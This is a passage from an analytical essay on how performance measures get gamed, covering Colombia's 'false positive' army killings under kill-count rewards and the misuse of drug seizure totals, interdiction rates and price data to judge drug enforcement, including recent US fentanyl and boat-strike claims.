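Colombia is a better test because the rewards had a fairly clear beginning and end and the pressure on commanders varied from place to place. Álvaro Uribe became president in August 2002 and expanded the army's war against FARC and the ELN, the country's two largest left-wing guerrilla groups. Acemoglu and colleagues date the period of strong rewards from the start of 2003 to the end of 2008. Many of the rewards were informal, such as leave, medals, training courses and better prospects of promotion. One soldier told a United Nations investigator that a killing by his unit earned 15 days' leave, and that soldiers tried to "earn" it before important holidays.

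In November 2005 the defence ministry issued a secret document, Directive 29, which added a formal scheme of payments for killing or capturing members of illegal groups, seizing weapons and supplying information. The money was in principle for outside informants, but the ministry did not explicitly exclude soldiers, and some received it. The scheme limited the number of rewards for top leaders to 15 but set no limit for lower-ranked guerrillas. No superior had to authorise the operation in advance, and units could justify a killing with intelligence they produced afterwards. A presidential decree the following year offered bonuses of up to 12 months' salary, but only for very senior people, and Acemoglu and colleagues do not hold it directly responsible for what followed.

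Soldiers killed civilians and presented them as guerrillas killed in combat. Colombians call these victims "false positives". The soldiers typically chose people at the margins of society, such as petty criminals, the homeless and the mentally ill. They abducted the victims or lured them to remote places, killed them and put weapons on the bodies. Some of the staging was careless. Photographs in the magazine *Semana* showed a victim with his boots on the wrong feet, and forensic tests found that a gun placed in a dead man's hand had not been fired. After the press revealed in 2008 that the army had abducted and murdered 22 men in Soacha, a town next to Bogotá, the government changed the directive and removed senior officers.

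The Special Jurisdiction for Peace (JEP) is the tribunal that Colombia created under its 2016 peace agreement with FARC. On 28 April 2026, it announced that it had raised its count of victims from 6,402 to 7,837, according to *Colombia’s JEP increases number of ‘false positive’ killings to 7,837* (Dorado Suaza, 2026). Justice Info's *More than 7,800 Colombian civilians murdered by military* reports that the earlier figure was for 2002 to 2008 and the new one is for 1990 to 2016. The tribunal has also compared more sources, and its president, Alejandro Ramelli, expects the number to rise again.

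Panza (2026), in *Expresidente Uribe reaccionó a 7.837 falsos positivos y arremetió contra Iván Cepeda*, reports Uribe's objection that the new total covers 18 years in which he did not govern. Uribe is right that not all of the increase can be attributed to his government. But according to Sur's *‘Falsos positivos’, crímenes de Estado*, the tribunal places 78 per cent of the victims in the peak period, when he was president. If that share refers to the new total, it comes to about 6,100 people.

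The JEP (2025) also reviewed a representative sample of 796 deaths that 19 military units on the Caribbean coast had reported as operational results between 2002 and 2008. It found that 604 of them, almost 76 per cent, were unlawful, so the units had reported about four times as many combat deaths as the tribunal could accept. The sample represents only those units, and the percentage may not hold for the rest of the army.

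### Colonels, generals and weak courts

A more intense war might have killed more civilians by accident, and officers might then have covered up their mistakes. Acemoglu and colleagues extended the multitask model to distinguish this from deliberate murder. In their version, an officer can raise his count through real combat or by murdering civilians, and the quality of the local courts determines how many of the murders he can pass off as combat deaths.

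In a simple version, no civilian dies by accident, both kinds of effort are equally tiring, and each makes the other harder to the same degree as in the earlier example. The officer's reward is 6 for each unit of his score.

| Share of false kills he can pass off | Effort on real combat | Effort on false kills | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Three-quarters | 5 | 2 | 6.5 |
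| All | 4 | 4 | 8 |

As courts weaken, the score rises by a third even though real combat falls by a third. Doubling the reward doubles every effort and score in the table. Murders therefore double where courts are weak, but stay at zero where courts expose half of the false kills.

The model predicts that stronger rewards will increase false positives most where commanders care most about promotion and where courts are weakest. Colombia's army almost tripled in size between 2002 and 2010, ran short of generals and put colonels in charge of brigades. Promotion from colonel to general is the hardest step in a Colombian officer's career, so colonels commanding brigades had more to gain from a high count than generals in the same post.

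Acemoglu and colleagues followed 893 municipalities from 2000 to 2010. They measured the weakness of local courts by the share of complaints against public officials in 1995–1999 that concerned judicial staff. They took records of the killings from CINEP, a Jesuit research centre that relies on press reports and local organisations, especially the clergy. They tested whether false positives rose more after 2003 in places with more colonels or weaker courts, after allowing for permanent differences between municipalities and nationwide changes from year to year.

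Before 2003, municipalities averaged 0.010 false-positive incidents a year. The average rose to 0.132 during the reward period and fell to 0.007 afterwards. Incidents in which troops killed real rebels rose only slightly, from 0.41 to 0.44 a year, and the number of rebels killed in them fell by about a third. False positives rose significantly more where colonels commanded and where courts were weak, and neither difference appeared in 2002 or 2009. Killings of real rebels did not rise more where courts were weak, which is evidence that the false positives were not accidents caused by harder fighting.

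These differences between places were small compared with the national increase. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that replacing every colonel with a general would have reduced false positives by 6 or 7 per cent, and bringing every court up to the best level would have reduced them by about 10 per cent. If the two effects add up, more than four-fifths of false positives would have remained even with both changes. The rewards may explain much of the rest, but they applied across the country, so a comparison between municipalities cannot measure their full effect. Acemoglu and colleagues also do not claim that their estimates are causal. Their result for colonels is less robust than their result for courts, because it shrinks by 30 to 50 per cent when the analysis allows each municipality its own trend, and in one version it is then no longer statistically significant.

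Testimony supports the result for colonels. Colonel Borja of Brigade XI confessed to 57 false positives. He described how the brigade's commander, another colonel, set targets for kills and worried about his ranking against other brigades. Officers who missed the quota had to leave. After a general took over the brigade and began to investigate, its reported kills fell from 181 a year to 60. Comisión Colombiana de Juristas' *Boletin 90* reports that the tribunal's first judgment on these killings, in September 2025, also described institutional incentives and operational pressure.

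Guerrilla attacks fell by about two-thirds under Uribe, from 0.96 a year in the average municipality before 2003 to 0.33 during the reward period. This was a real improvement in an outcome measure, but attacks did not fall further where commanders had the strongest reasons to pursue the rewards, which suggests that the rewards contributed little. A much larger army could have produced the same decline without them. The evidence that rewards drew effort away from real fighting is mixed. Where colonels commanded, the army launched fewer attacks on armed groups, but incidents in which it killed rebels seem to have increased slightly.

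### Remedies and how officers can defeat them

One remedy is to have someone other than the rewarded officers verify the count. Acemoglu and colleagues cite the economist Canice Prendergast's rule that an employer should never pay for performance when the same person diagnoses the problem and cures it. A patrol that shoots a man and then decides that he was a guerrilla fills both roles. Civilian investigators in Colombia were already supposed to examine combat deaths, but the UN investigator cited estimates that as many as 98.5 per cent of alleged killings by the security forces went unpunished.

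Rewards also give officers a reason to undermine the people who check their counts. In the model, an officer usually gains from weaker courts, and he gains more when the rewards are larger. Acemoglu and colleagues found that complaints about judicial staff became relatively more common under colonels during the reward period, although a few extreme observations complicate that result. They also describe officers who worked to corrupt or block the courts. A verifier therefore needs protection from the local commander. CINEP and the JEP had more independence, but the JEP's findings came more than a decade after the killings, too late to correct the campaign.

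Another remedy is to pair the count with a second figure that should rise with it, such as the number of weapons captured. Comparing captured weapons with reported enemy dead raised suspicions about Speedy Express, but it would have worked badly in Colombia. Soldiers there planted weapons on their victims, including guns they had bought illegally or had seized earlier and never registered. Directive 29 paid for captured weapons too, so a staged killing could raise both figures.

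A paired figure is harder to fake when it comes from outside the unit. Acemoglu and colleagues cite the researcher Otero Prada, who compared official totals with the estimated size of the guerrilla groups. Between 2002 and 2007, the government reported that it had killed, captured or demobilised more than 50,000 guerrillas, when there were thought to be about 15,000. The guerrillas could have replaced their losses, but they would have needed at least 35,000 recruits in six years, and more to still have a force at the end. Captures may also have included people who were not full-time fighters, the same problem of definition that complicated the order of battle in Vietnam. The comparison can show that a national total is badly inflated, but not which brigade is responsible.

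Commanders can also keep the count for planning but not use it to decide promotions. This follows most directly from Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument for fixed wages, and it would remove much of the reason to cheat. It is hard to do, because superiors who can see a ranking may favour the officers at the top of it whatever the promotion rules say. In Colombia, informal rewards began before Directive 29, and the commander of Brigade XI wanted to top a ranking of brigades. An army also has to promote people on some basis, and a board with no results to consider may reward loyalty or caution.

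Sceptics object that officers will learn to game any measure that replaces the count. If the army rewards captures, officers can arrest innocent people. If it rewards a fall in attacks, they can leave attacks unreported. Even homicide statistics are open to dispute. Human rights training is not a reliable sign of good conduct either. One soldier said that a sergeant involved in false positives received a trip to the United States for a human rights course as a reward, and resumed the killings when he returned.

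The objection is correct, but some measures are still less bad than others. Verification can work without catching every false kill or checking every report. In the example with courts, the officer stops murdering civilians once he can pass off only half of the false kills as real. If three-quarters of a unit's reported kills are false, as on the Caribbean coast, an inspector who picks three reports at random has a 98 per cent chance of picking at least one that is false. The inspector still has to be able to recognise a staged killing, and the unit must have no say in which reports the inspector sees.

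## Drug seizure totals

Police can weigh, test and lock up the drugs they seize, so a seizure total is much harder to invent than a body count. But it is an output measure and covers only the drugs that did not reach users. To learn anything about the rest, an analyst has to know how much the traffickers shipped.

### Seizures, flow and the interdiction rate

The interdiction rate is the share of a smuggled flow that the authorities seize or destroy on the way. By definition:

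*seizures = interdiction rate × flow*

Suppose traffickers ship 1,000 tonnes of cocaine towards a country in a year and the authorities seize 20 per cent of it, or 200 tonnes. The other 800 tonnes arrive. If the seizure total changes the next year, the traffickers may have shipped a different amount or the authorities may have seized a different share.

| | Shipped (tonnes) | Interdiction rate | Seized (tonnes) | Arrives (tonnes) |
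|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1,000 | 20% | 200 | 800 |
| Traffickers ship less | 700 | 20% | 140 | 560 |
| Authorities catch a smaller share | 1,000 | 14% | 140 | 860 |
| Authorities catch a larger share | 1,000 | 30% | 300 | 700 |
| Traffickers ship more | 1,500 | 20% | 300 | 1,200 |

If seizures fall to 140 tonnes, the amount of cocaine that arrives could have fallen by 30 per cent or risen by 7.5 per cent. If seizures rise to 300 tonnes, the amount that arrives could have fallen by 12.5 per cent or risen by 50 per cent.

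People interpret seizure totals in two opposite ways, which the encyclopedia article *Seizures of Drugs* (Reuter and Grittner) calls "extreme assumptions". Some take a larger total to mean more damage to the smugglers, which follows only if the flow of drugs stays the same. The US State Department took this view when it called 2003 "a good year" for interdiction in Latin America (Walsh 2004, *Are We There Yet?*), although cocaine was then close to its lowest price in two decades. Others take a larger total to mean that smugglers are shipping more, which follows only if the interdiction rate stays the same. Reuter and Grittner add that this rate depends on the smugglers' care as well as the authorities' skill. When a good harvest makes lost cocaine cheap to replace, smugglers may spend less on hiding it, and the authorities then catch a larger share without having improved.

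Drug seizures can fall because less is being trafficked or because traffickers are hiding it better. Drug Policy Facts' *Interdiction*, a collection of extracts from official reports, includes a comparison by the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) of cocaine seizures in the United States and Europe, which fell in both places after the mid-2000s. Cocaine use also fell in the United States, so UNODC inferred that less was arriving. In western and central Europe, seizures fell by about half while use held steady. Traffickers there seem to have moved their cocaine into shipping containers, where the volume of legal trade helped to hide it. UNODC could distinguish the two cases only because it had separate information about drug use.

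South African authorities reported seizing no more than 1.5 tonnes of cocaine a year for nearly a decade, then almost 6 tonnes in 2021. Scaturro and Eligh (2024) argue in *Measuring the Scope and Scale of the Illicit Drug Trade* that large amounts had been passing through all along. The police caught more in 2021 because of three international intelligence operations and tip-offs from foreign agencies about particular shipments. An analyst who used seizures to estimate trafficking would have inferred years of little cocaine traffic followed by a sudden boom.

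Global cocaine seizures follow production fairly closely over long periods. UNODC found a correlation of 0.88 between the two from 2005 to 2020. But seizures grew by 125 per cent between 2010 and 2020 while estimated production grew by 75 per cent, so the interdiction rate seems to have risen by nearly 30 per cent. Police forces could fairly take some credit for that, although UNODC concluded that the rate had not risen enough to reduce the amount of cocaine available to users.

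### Dividing seizures by the flow

The obvious fix is to report the interdiction rate itself. In 2007, the White House Office of National Drug Control Policy (ONDCP) set a goal for the United States and its partners to remove 40 per cent of the cocaine moving through the transit zone between South America and the United States. It first set a deadline of 2014, then moved it to 2015. According to ONDCP's *2010 National Drug Control Strategy* (2010), traffickers had been getting 75 to 80 per cent of their cocaine shipments through for two decades.

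Officials calculated this removal rate by adding the cocaine that agencies had seized to the cocaine that smugglers had verifiably thrown overboard or lost, then dividing the sum by all documented cocaine movement. Sixteen organisations regularly reviewed the records of individual shipments and decided which were reliable enough to include. The rate was 28 per cent in 2006, 23 per cent in 2007, 20 per cent in 2008 and 25 per cent in 2009, when the interim target was 27.5 per cent.

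The removal rate is a better measure than tonnage because a record seizure total does not raise it if shipments have grown just as fast. Its weakness is that it counts only documented movement. If another 400 tonnes went undocumented, the true rate in ONDCP's example would be under 19 per cent. Better intelligence can also lower the reported rate. If analysts found evidence of 300 of those undocumented tonnes, documented movement would rise to 1,500 tonnes and the reported rate would drop to 20 per cent, even though neither trafficking nor seizures had changed. And if the government sent its surveillance aircraft elsewhere and documented movement dropped to 750 tonnes, agencies that still removed 300 would reach the 40 per cent goal.

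The same problem affects comparisons between years. Suppose agencies documented the whole flow in 2008 but only four-fifths of it in 2009. The true removal rate would have been 20 per cent in both years, and the reported improvement to 25 per cent would have come entirely from the missing records.

Even an accurate seizure rate does not determine how much cocaine arrives. Traffickers who ship 1,200 tonnes and lose 25 per cent deliver 900 tonnes. If they lose 40 per cent, they can still deliver 900 by shipping 1,500, and whether they do so depends largely on the cost of the extra cocaine.

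The amount seized can be wrong too. According to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, UNODC estimated that the world produced 3,708 tonnes of cocaine in 2023 and that authorities seized 2,275 tonnes, both records. Dividing the second figure by the first gives an interdiction rate of 61 per cent, which is almost certainly too high. UNODC states production as pure cocaine, but seized cocaine contains moisture and cutting agents, and two agencies that cooperate on a large seizure may both report it. If the seized cocaine averaged 60 per cent purity, the rate would be 37 per cent even if no seizure was counted twice.

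A seizure rate also leaves out the loads that traffickers never send because they expect to lose them. In an older guide to performance measures, the U.S. Coast Guard tried to include these through a "smuggler success rate". This was the cocaine that arrived on non-commercial vessels as a share of what traffickers would have sent if the Coast Guard had not been there. The Coast Guard calculated that supply by this route would begin to fall below demand once smuggler success dropped to 38 per cent and the seizure rate reached 18.7 per cent.

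Suppose traffickers would send 100 tonnes if the Coast Guard did not patrol. At the guide's threshold, 38 tonnes arrive. If the Coast Guard's seizures are the only losses, the traffickers must have sent about 47 tonnes, of which the crews seized 9. Deterrence kept the other 53 tonnes from being sent, about six times as much as the crews seized. An agency that seizes little can therefore fairly cite deterrence, as Builder's border guards could. But the 100 tonnes has to be estimated, because it is the amount traffickers would have sent without patrols. The Coast Guard warned that the difficulty of measuring the flow limited confidence even in its simpler seizure rate.

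The US Department of Homeland Security's border metrics report for 2022, as quoted by Drug Policy Facts, calls cocaine seizures "an output metric" and classes the seizure rate as an output too. It notes that some analysts also use seizures as a rough indicator of attempted imports, which would be an outcome.

The department's own seizure rate shows how uncertain the flow can be. The Defense Intelligence Agency estimated how much cocaine left South America for the United States, then subtracted what agencies had removed, what people had consumed on the way and what had gone to other countries. This left 1,174 tonnes in 2021. Customs officers seized 35 tonnes that year, or 2.98 per cent, up from an average of 2.69 per cent over the previous five years. But the report defined the rate as covering only land crossings, where officers seized 10.7 tonnes. The government did not know how much of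 the flow used those crossings. The rate was 0.9 per cent if all of it did, or 2.7 per cent if a third did. The reported rise of 0.29 percentage points means very little because it is much smaller than the gap between those two rates.

### Lives saved by seizures

On 30 April 2025 the US attorney general, Pam Bondi, told a Cabinet meeting that Justice Department agencies had seized more than 22 million fentanyl pills and 3,400 kilograms of fentanyl since President Donald Trump took office that January. She said this had saved 258 million lives, or three-quarters of the country's population. The department gave its calculation to FactCheck.org, which published it in *Bondi Far Overstates the Impact of Fentanyl Seizures on American Lives*:

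*3,400 kg × 15.18% purity ÷ 2 mg per deadly dose = 258,060,000 deadly doses*

The day before, Bondi had put the number of lives saved at 119 million. That figure matches a count by the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which the fact-checking site PolitiFact found on the agency's website. The DEA said that the 22.2 million pills and 3,100 pounds of powder it had seized represented "over 119 million deadly doses". At 15.18 per cent purity, the powder contains about 107 million deadly doses. DEA (2025) equated one seizure of 2.7 million pills with nearly 1.5 million deadly doses, and at that ratio 22.2 million pills add about 12 million, for a total of 119 million.

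But 3,100 pounds is about 1,400 kilograms, and PolitiFact found it unclear where Bondi's figure of 3,400 kilograms came from. By the DEA's count, her larger figure was therefore more than double what it should have been, even as a number of doses.

Those doses would equal lives saved only if each one would have killed a different person and traffickers did not replace the seized drugs. Synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl, killed about 55,000 Americans in the 2024 fiscal year, or about 15,000 in 100 days. If the seizures had prevented one in ten of those 15,000 deaths, they would have saved about 1,500 lives, an excellent result for any drug policy. Bondi's claim is about 170,000 times as large.

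One reasonable defence of counting deadly doses is that it tells the public how potent fentanyl is. Anthony Cangelosi, a lecturer who used to investigate drug imports for the Department of Homeland Security, told FactCheck.org that the seized fentanyl could have killed that many people. Earlier attorneys general used the same conversion. In January 2023, Merrick Garland described seizures of 379 million doses as enough to kill every American. Garland was talking about what the drug could do, but Bondi used the same kind of figure to make a claim about what the seizures had prevented.

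Trump makes a similar claim about cocaine, saying that each US strike on a suspected drug boat saves 25,000 American lives. The US military began the strikes on 2 September 2025 in the Caribbean and later extended them to the eastern Pacific, in a campaign it named Operation Southern Spear. Reason (2026) multiplied Trump's figure by the 37 vessels destroyed by late January and got 925,000 lives, 11 times the number of Americans who died of overdoses in 2024. By 1 December 2026 the military had destroyed at least 81 vessels and killed at least 249 people (Rios, Schmitz and Stiles, 2026, *US military strikes on alleged drug vessels have killed at least 249 people*). Trump's figure would now imply just over two million lives saved.

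Overdoses of all drugs killed about 70,000 Americans in 2025, according to provisional federal figures in Becker's Behavioral Health's *Drug overdose deaths fall in 42 states*. At that rate, two million deaths would take about 29 years. Cocaine, the main illegal cargo on these routes, was involved in nearly 20,000 deaths in the year to August 2025, according to *US overdose deaths continue decline in 2025*. One boat's cargo would therefore have to kill more people than cocaine kills in the whole country in a year. Briceño (2026) points out in *What to know about US boat strikes as death toll grows* that the administration has also given no evidence of what drugs the boats carried or how much.

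### When rising and falling seizures both count as success

In January 2026 Trump said that drugs entering the United States by sea were "down 97%", and by April he put the drop at 98.2 per cent. When The Associated Press asked for the source, the White House cited seizures by Customs and Border Protection (CBP), according to *Trump says drug trafficking by sea is down 98.2%*. CBP seized 223,923 pounds of drugs in open and coastal waters in July 2025 and 4,463 pounds in November, a fall of 98.0 per cent.

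The White House treated seizures as a direct measure of how much was being smuggled, and it started from a very unusual month. PolitiFact's *Is Trump right that drugs entering the US by sea have dropped by 97%?* (2026) found that the July total included 203,000 pounds of marijuana, although CBP normally seizes about 20,000 pounds of all drugs in a month. Measured from that normal level, seizures had fallen by about 78 per cent by November. By March 2026 the monthly total had risen to 28,500 pounds. By the White House's reasoning, smuggling by sea had grown more than sixfold since November, during the air strikes, and was above its normal level.

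The Coast Guard, which makes most US drug seizures at sea, had meanwhile reported seizing 510,000 pounds of cocaine in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, about three times its usual 167,000. It called this a success in "preventing the flow of dangerous drugs into American communities". The government therefore presented lower seizures by one agency and higher seizures by another as evidence of the same achievement.

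Both claims could be true. The Coast Guard makes many of its seizures in international waters, and larger seizures there would leave less for CBP to find near the coast. But CBP's decline was mainly in marijuana, while the Coast Guard's increase was in cocaine. Dessa Bergen-Cico, a professor of public health at Syracuse University, told The Associated Press that military and Coast Guard operations had also partly displaced CBP's work at sea, which would reduce its seizures regardless of what smugglers did. Officials could have made both claims easier to test by announcing before the strikes whether they expected each total to rise or fall.

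The 97 per cent figure is not a valid measure of drug flow, whichever months are chosen. Gore (2026), in *Trump Makes Unsupported Claims About Drug Flows*, notes that nobody has comprehensive data on the drugs traffickers send to the United States, including those the authorities miss.

### Evidence about the boat strikes

The Pentagon's claims are much more modest than Trump's, and its evidence is better. Humire, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress in March 2026 that movements of drug vessels had fallen by 20 per cent in the Caribbean and 25 per cent in the eastern Pacific since the first strike, and that the cocaine flow had fallen by more than 20 per cent (*U.S. Military Posture & National Security Challenges in the Western Hemisphere*, 2026). U.S. Southern Command, which runs the operation, reported his Caribbean figure as 30 per cent. By September, officials were claiming reductions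 of 60 to 65 per cent in the Caribbean and nearly 50 per cent in key parts of the eastern Pacific, according to Seapower's *Officials Provide Update on Operation Southern Spear 1 Year After its Launch* (2026).

Vessel movements are closer to an outcome than seizures are, because they track what traffickers are doing. But US forces can only count the movements they detect, and a count of boats does not measure their cargo. If traffickers replace 100 boats carrying one tonne each with 50 boats carrying two tonnes each, movements fall by half but the amount shipped stays the same.

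Humire acknowledged a "balloon effect", in which traffic from the eastern Caribbean had shifted through Venezuela and Guyana into Suriname. The Washington Post's *67 boat strikes. 221 dead. The cocaine hasn’t slowed, officials report* (2026) describes a DEA assessment which found that traffickers had switched to larger boats, coastal routes and aircraft. DEA analysts had seen signs of disruption two months into the campaign, but later concluded that the smugglers had adapted and that the strikes had not affected the US cocaine supply.

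Overdose deaths are an outcome measure, and they have fallen substantially. Humire told Congress that the administration had achieved a drop of nearly 20 per cent "as early as September 2025". The boat strikes began that month, so they cannot explain the drop. Deaths had already fallen by 21 per cent, from 92,000 to 73,000, in the year to August 2025, before the strikes. CDC's *U.S. Overdose Deaths Decrease for Third Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) dates the start of the decline to well before Trump's return to office. Experts told Cuno-Booth (2026), in *Trump Officials Overstate Role in Drug-Death Decline*, that there was little evidence that his enforcement policies had been a major cause. Most fentanyl enters the country by land, so any effect of the boat strikes should appear mainly in deaths involving cocaine.

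The Coast Guard's seizures are small compared with cocaine production. UNODC estimates that 4,100 tonnes were produced in 2024, about 390 more than in 2023. That increase alone is larger than the Coast Guard's record for a year's seizures, 510,000 pounds (about 231 tonnes).

Nobody has published cargo figures for the boats the military destroyed. In December 2025 a Coast Guard crew found 3,715 pounds of cocaine on one boat off Florida, the largest seizure by a small-boat station in 30 years. If all 81 destroyed vessels had carried that much, which is a generous assumption, the strikes would have destroyed about 137 tonnes in 15 months, or roughly 3 per cent of one year's global production. That would be a larger share of the cocaine bound for the United States, because much of the world's supply goes elsewhere.

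The Pentagon's best defence of the strikes rests on disruption to traffickers rather than tonnage. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, told The Washington Post that traffickers have always adapted, and that their new tactics show the strikes are imposing "systemic friction". General Francis Donovan, who commands the operation, conceded to senators that strikes are "probably not the most effective tool", but argued that they could help as one of many kinds of pressure between the coca field and the buyer. This is plausible, since a smuggler who needs a bigger boat and a longer route is worse off even if he delivers his cargo. The officials Seapower quotes sensibly define victory as cartels that cannot hold territory, export violence or kill Americans with imported drugs, but a count of destroyed boats does not measure any of those things.

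The strikes may also be making the flow harder to estimate. A DEA official told the Post that the agency was pulling low-level informants out of the field so that US forces would not kill them by mistake. Those informants had reported on routes and meeting points, and analysts need that information to estimate how much cocaine is getting past the boats and aircraft.

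## Price, purity and consumption as evidence of reduced supply

Analysts cannot measure how much cocaine gets past patrol boats and aircraft, but they can find out what buyers pay for it. Economists who study drug enforcement regard this price as better evidence than the tonnage seized. They argue that police and coastguards rarely stop a drug from reaching a large market but do make it more expensive to supply, and that people use less of a drug when its price rises. A successful campaign should therefore raise the price, whether seizures rise or fall.

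Analysts have to adjust the price for purity, because a dealer can dilute a drug instead of charging more for it. The purity-adjusted price is the price per gram divided by the share of the product that is the drug. A gram of cocaine that costs $75 and is 30 per cent pure has a purity-adjusted price of $250. If the dealer keeps the price at $75 but dilutes the powder to 15 per cent, the purity-adjusted price doubles to $500.

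### How enforcement raises the price

*Sealing the Borders* (Reuter, Crawford and Cave, 1988), a RAND study for the Pentagon, is the best-known statement of this argument. Congress had considered making the armed forces mainly responsible for stopping drug imports, and the Pentagon wanted to know how much cocaine and marijuana use would fall if the military did more.

Reuter and colleagues considered three ways interdiction could reduce drug use. It could physically limit the amount entering the country, but they thought this implausible because source countries produced more than enough to replace what the authorities seized. It could make supplies unreliable, so that some users gave up. That might happen in an isolated town with one dealer, but the national market had many importers, and both dealers and users kept stocks. The remaining possibility was that interdiction raised the price.

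Enforcement can increase what a smuggler pays for drugs, transport and people. He has to replace the cargoes and boats he loses, and pilots and crews want more money when they are more likely to go to prison. Reuter and colleagues estimated this risk for the crews of marijuana boats by multiplying the chances of arrest and conviction by the average sentence. The Coast Guard seized about as many boats in 1985 as in 1981, but the expected prison time per trip fell from 5.2 months to 2.9 months, mainly because smugglers had switched to smaller loads and made more trips.

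Smugglers pass their higher costs on to importers, who pass them on to wholesalers and eventually to users. The study's main measure of interdiction was therefore the gap between a drug's price on leaving the source country and on arriving in the United States. Unlike the retail price, this gap does not change much when street dealers face more arrests or when growers have a good harvest.

### Replacement cost

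Police often announce the street value of the drugs they seize, but the smuggler loses much less than that. He loses the cost of replacing the drugs, which is their price in the source country plus the cost of getting them to the place where they were seized.

In 1985 a kilogram of cocaine cost about $6,250 at export and $40,000 on arrival. The export price leaves out transport and wages, while the arrival price includes the smuggler's profit, so Reuter and colleagues took the midpoint, $23,125, as a rough replacement cost. They estimated that the price rose about tenfold from import to retail, which would make the street value $400,000, or 17 times the replacement cost. A kilogram seized from a city wholesaler costs more to replace than one seized at sea, because the wholesaler has already paid the importer's price for it.

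Cocaine seizures rose almost fifteenfold by weight between 1981 and 1985. The cost of replacing what was seized rose only about eightfold after inflation, because cocaine had become cheaper. By the midpoint estimate, replacing the cocaine seized in 1985 cost about $580 million, while users spent roughly $25 billion on the drug.

### From the border to the street

Reuter (1988), in *Quantity Illusions and Paradoxes of Drug Interdiction*, uses 1987 prices, when cocaine cost about $30,000 a kilogram on import and $250,000 per pure kilogram at retail. Suppose tougher interdiction raises the import price by 10 per cent, or $3,000. Dealers further down the chain then pay more to hold stock and face a greater risk of theft, so the retail price may rise by more than $3,000, but Reuter thought it would rise by less than $6,000.

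This assumes that dealers add a roughly fixed amount to what they paid. If they instead add a fixed percentage, a 10 per cent rise in what they pay also raises the retail price by 10 per cent. The effect on use depends on how dealers set their markup and on how strongly users respond to price.

| | Retail price rises by $6,000 | Retail price rises by 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Increase per pure kilogram | $6,000 (2.4%) | $25,000 (10%) |
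| Fall in use if each 1% on the price cuts use by 3% | about 7% | about 30% |
| Fall in use if each 1% on the price cuts use by 0.5% | about 1% | about 5% |

Reuter argued that competition should prevent percentage markups, because a dealer who charged only for his costs and risks could undercut the others. But he acknowledged the "uncomfortable truth" that retail prices had recently fallen almost in proportion to import prices. If dealers use percentage markups, interdiction affects retail prices much more than his example suggests.

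Higher prices do not necessarily make traffickers poorer either. If a 10 per cent rise in price reduces use by 5 per cent, users spend 4.5 per cent more in total. Growers also earn money from cocaine that the authorities later seize, so Reuter and colleagues concluded that interdiction had probably increased export earnings in Bolivia, Colombia and Peru. A higher price is evidence that a campaign is reducing drug use, but the campaign may also be making its adversary richer.

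### Simulating the smugglers' response

Reuter and colleagues also built a computer simulation in which smugglers chose among eleven routes and learned from their losses which to avoid. Ten of the routes initially carried a 20 per cent chance of losing a load. The eleventh, a land crossing by individual couriers, was safer but cost more in wages.

Raising the risk to 50 per cent on five routes increased seizures by 58 per cent and smuggling costs by 38 per cent, but raised the total cost of getting cocaine to users by only about 4 per cent. When the risk rose on all ten routes, smuggling costs went up by 70 per cent and the total cost by less than 10 per cent.

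In further runs that let consumption respond to price, cocaine use fell by 15 per cent with five dangerous routes and 25 per cent with ten. These are probably overestimates, because the researchers deliberately assumed that users were very sensitive to price. Marijuana use fell by 60 per cent with ten dangerous routes, because smuggling costs make up more of its final price. However, the simulation left out American growers, who could have replaced the imports.

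Many of the inputs were educated guesses, so the percentages are not forecasts. The more reliable result is that the cost of supplying users grows much less than seizures do, because smuggling accounted for so little of cocaine's retail price.

### Falling prices over the long run

Measured by tonnage or interdiction rate, the campaign against cocaine smuggling improved quickly in the 1980s, but import prices fell. Civilian agencies more than doubled their spending on interdiction between 1981 and 1986, and the share of cocaine they seized rose from 2–4 per cent in 1981 to 16–23 per cent in 1985. Between 1981 and 1986, the import price fell from $60,000 a kilogram to $35,000. The gap between export and import prices, which reflects what smugglers charged to bring cocaine into the country, also fell, from $40,900 in 1983 to $28,000 in 1986.

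Werb, Kerr and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing the impact of drug law enforcement on illegal drug supply*, looked for the same pattern over a longer period and in more countries. They found seven government monitoring systems with at least ten years of data and used their figures from 1990 onwards.

| Market and period | Drug | Change in price after inflation |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1990–2007 (also adjusted for purity) | Heroin | −81% |
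| | Cocaine | −80% |
| | Cannabis | −86% |
| Europe, 1990–2009 | Opiates | −74% |
| | Cocaine | −51% |
| Australia, 2000–2010 | Heroin | −49% |
| | Cocaine | −14% |
| | Cannabis | −49% |

All of the price trends except the one for Australian cocaine were statistically significant. Purity rose for all three drugs in the United States, but only the increase for cannabis was significant.

The study only partly supports the claim people often cite it for, that prices fell while seizures rose. The DEA seized more than five times as much cannabis in 2010 as in 1990, and European heroin seizures nearly quintupled between 1995 and 2009. Cocaine prices also fell, but the DEA's cocaine seizures fell by about half, and those in Bolivia, Colombia and Peru fell by 81 per cent.

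Werb and colleagues concluded that efforts to control the market through law enforcement were failing. But falling prices do not show what drugs would have cost without enforcement, because farmers, chemists and smugglers may have become better at their work. Reuter and colleagues estimated that if smugglers could post cocaine like any other parcel, transport would cost a few dollars a kilogram. Almost all of the $28,000 gap in 1986 therefore came from the drug being illegal and the risks of handling it. Enforcement may well keep prices far above those in a legal market, even though extra spending on it has not raised them. A government deciding whether to expand a campaign needs to know the effect of extra spending, and the long-run figures on that are discouraging.

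### The methamphetamine shock of 1995

One US operation did cut supply sharply. In May 1995 the government shut down two companies that appear to have supplied more than half of the precursor chemicals that traffickers used to make methamphetamine. The economists Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia studied what followed in *The War on Drugs* (2009), using hospital, treatment and arrest records from California.

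The price of methamphetamine tripled, and its purity fell from 90 per cent to 20 per cent. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50 per cent, treatment admissions by 35 per cent, and methamphetamine use among arrestees by 55 per cent. Dobkin and Nicosia found no substantial fall in property or violent crime after the operation.

The effect was mostly temporary. The price returned to its old level within four months, while purity and hospital admissions took about 18 months to nearly recover. An official who looked only at the price in the autumn of 1995 would have thought the shock was over, even though admissions were still far below their earlier level.

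The operation succeeded because manufacturers depended heavily on two suppliers and could not replace them immediately. In the RAND study's terms, it came close to putting a physical limit on supply. Such a limit is much harder to impose on the cocaine trade, which has many growers and smugglers. *Analysis of the UK Government’s 10-Year Drugs Strategy* lists other isolated falls in supply, including those of heroin in Australia in 2000 and western Europe in 2010. These were also temporary, and it is unclear why they occurred when other enforcement efforts had no such effect.

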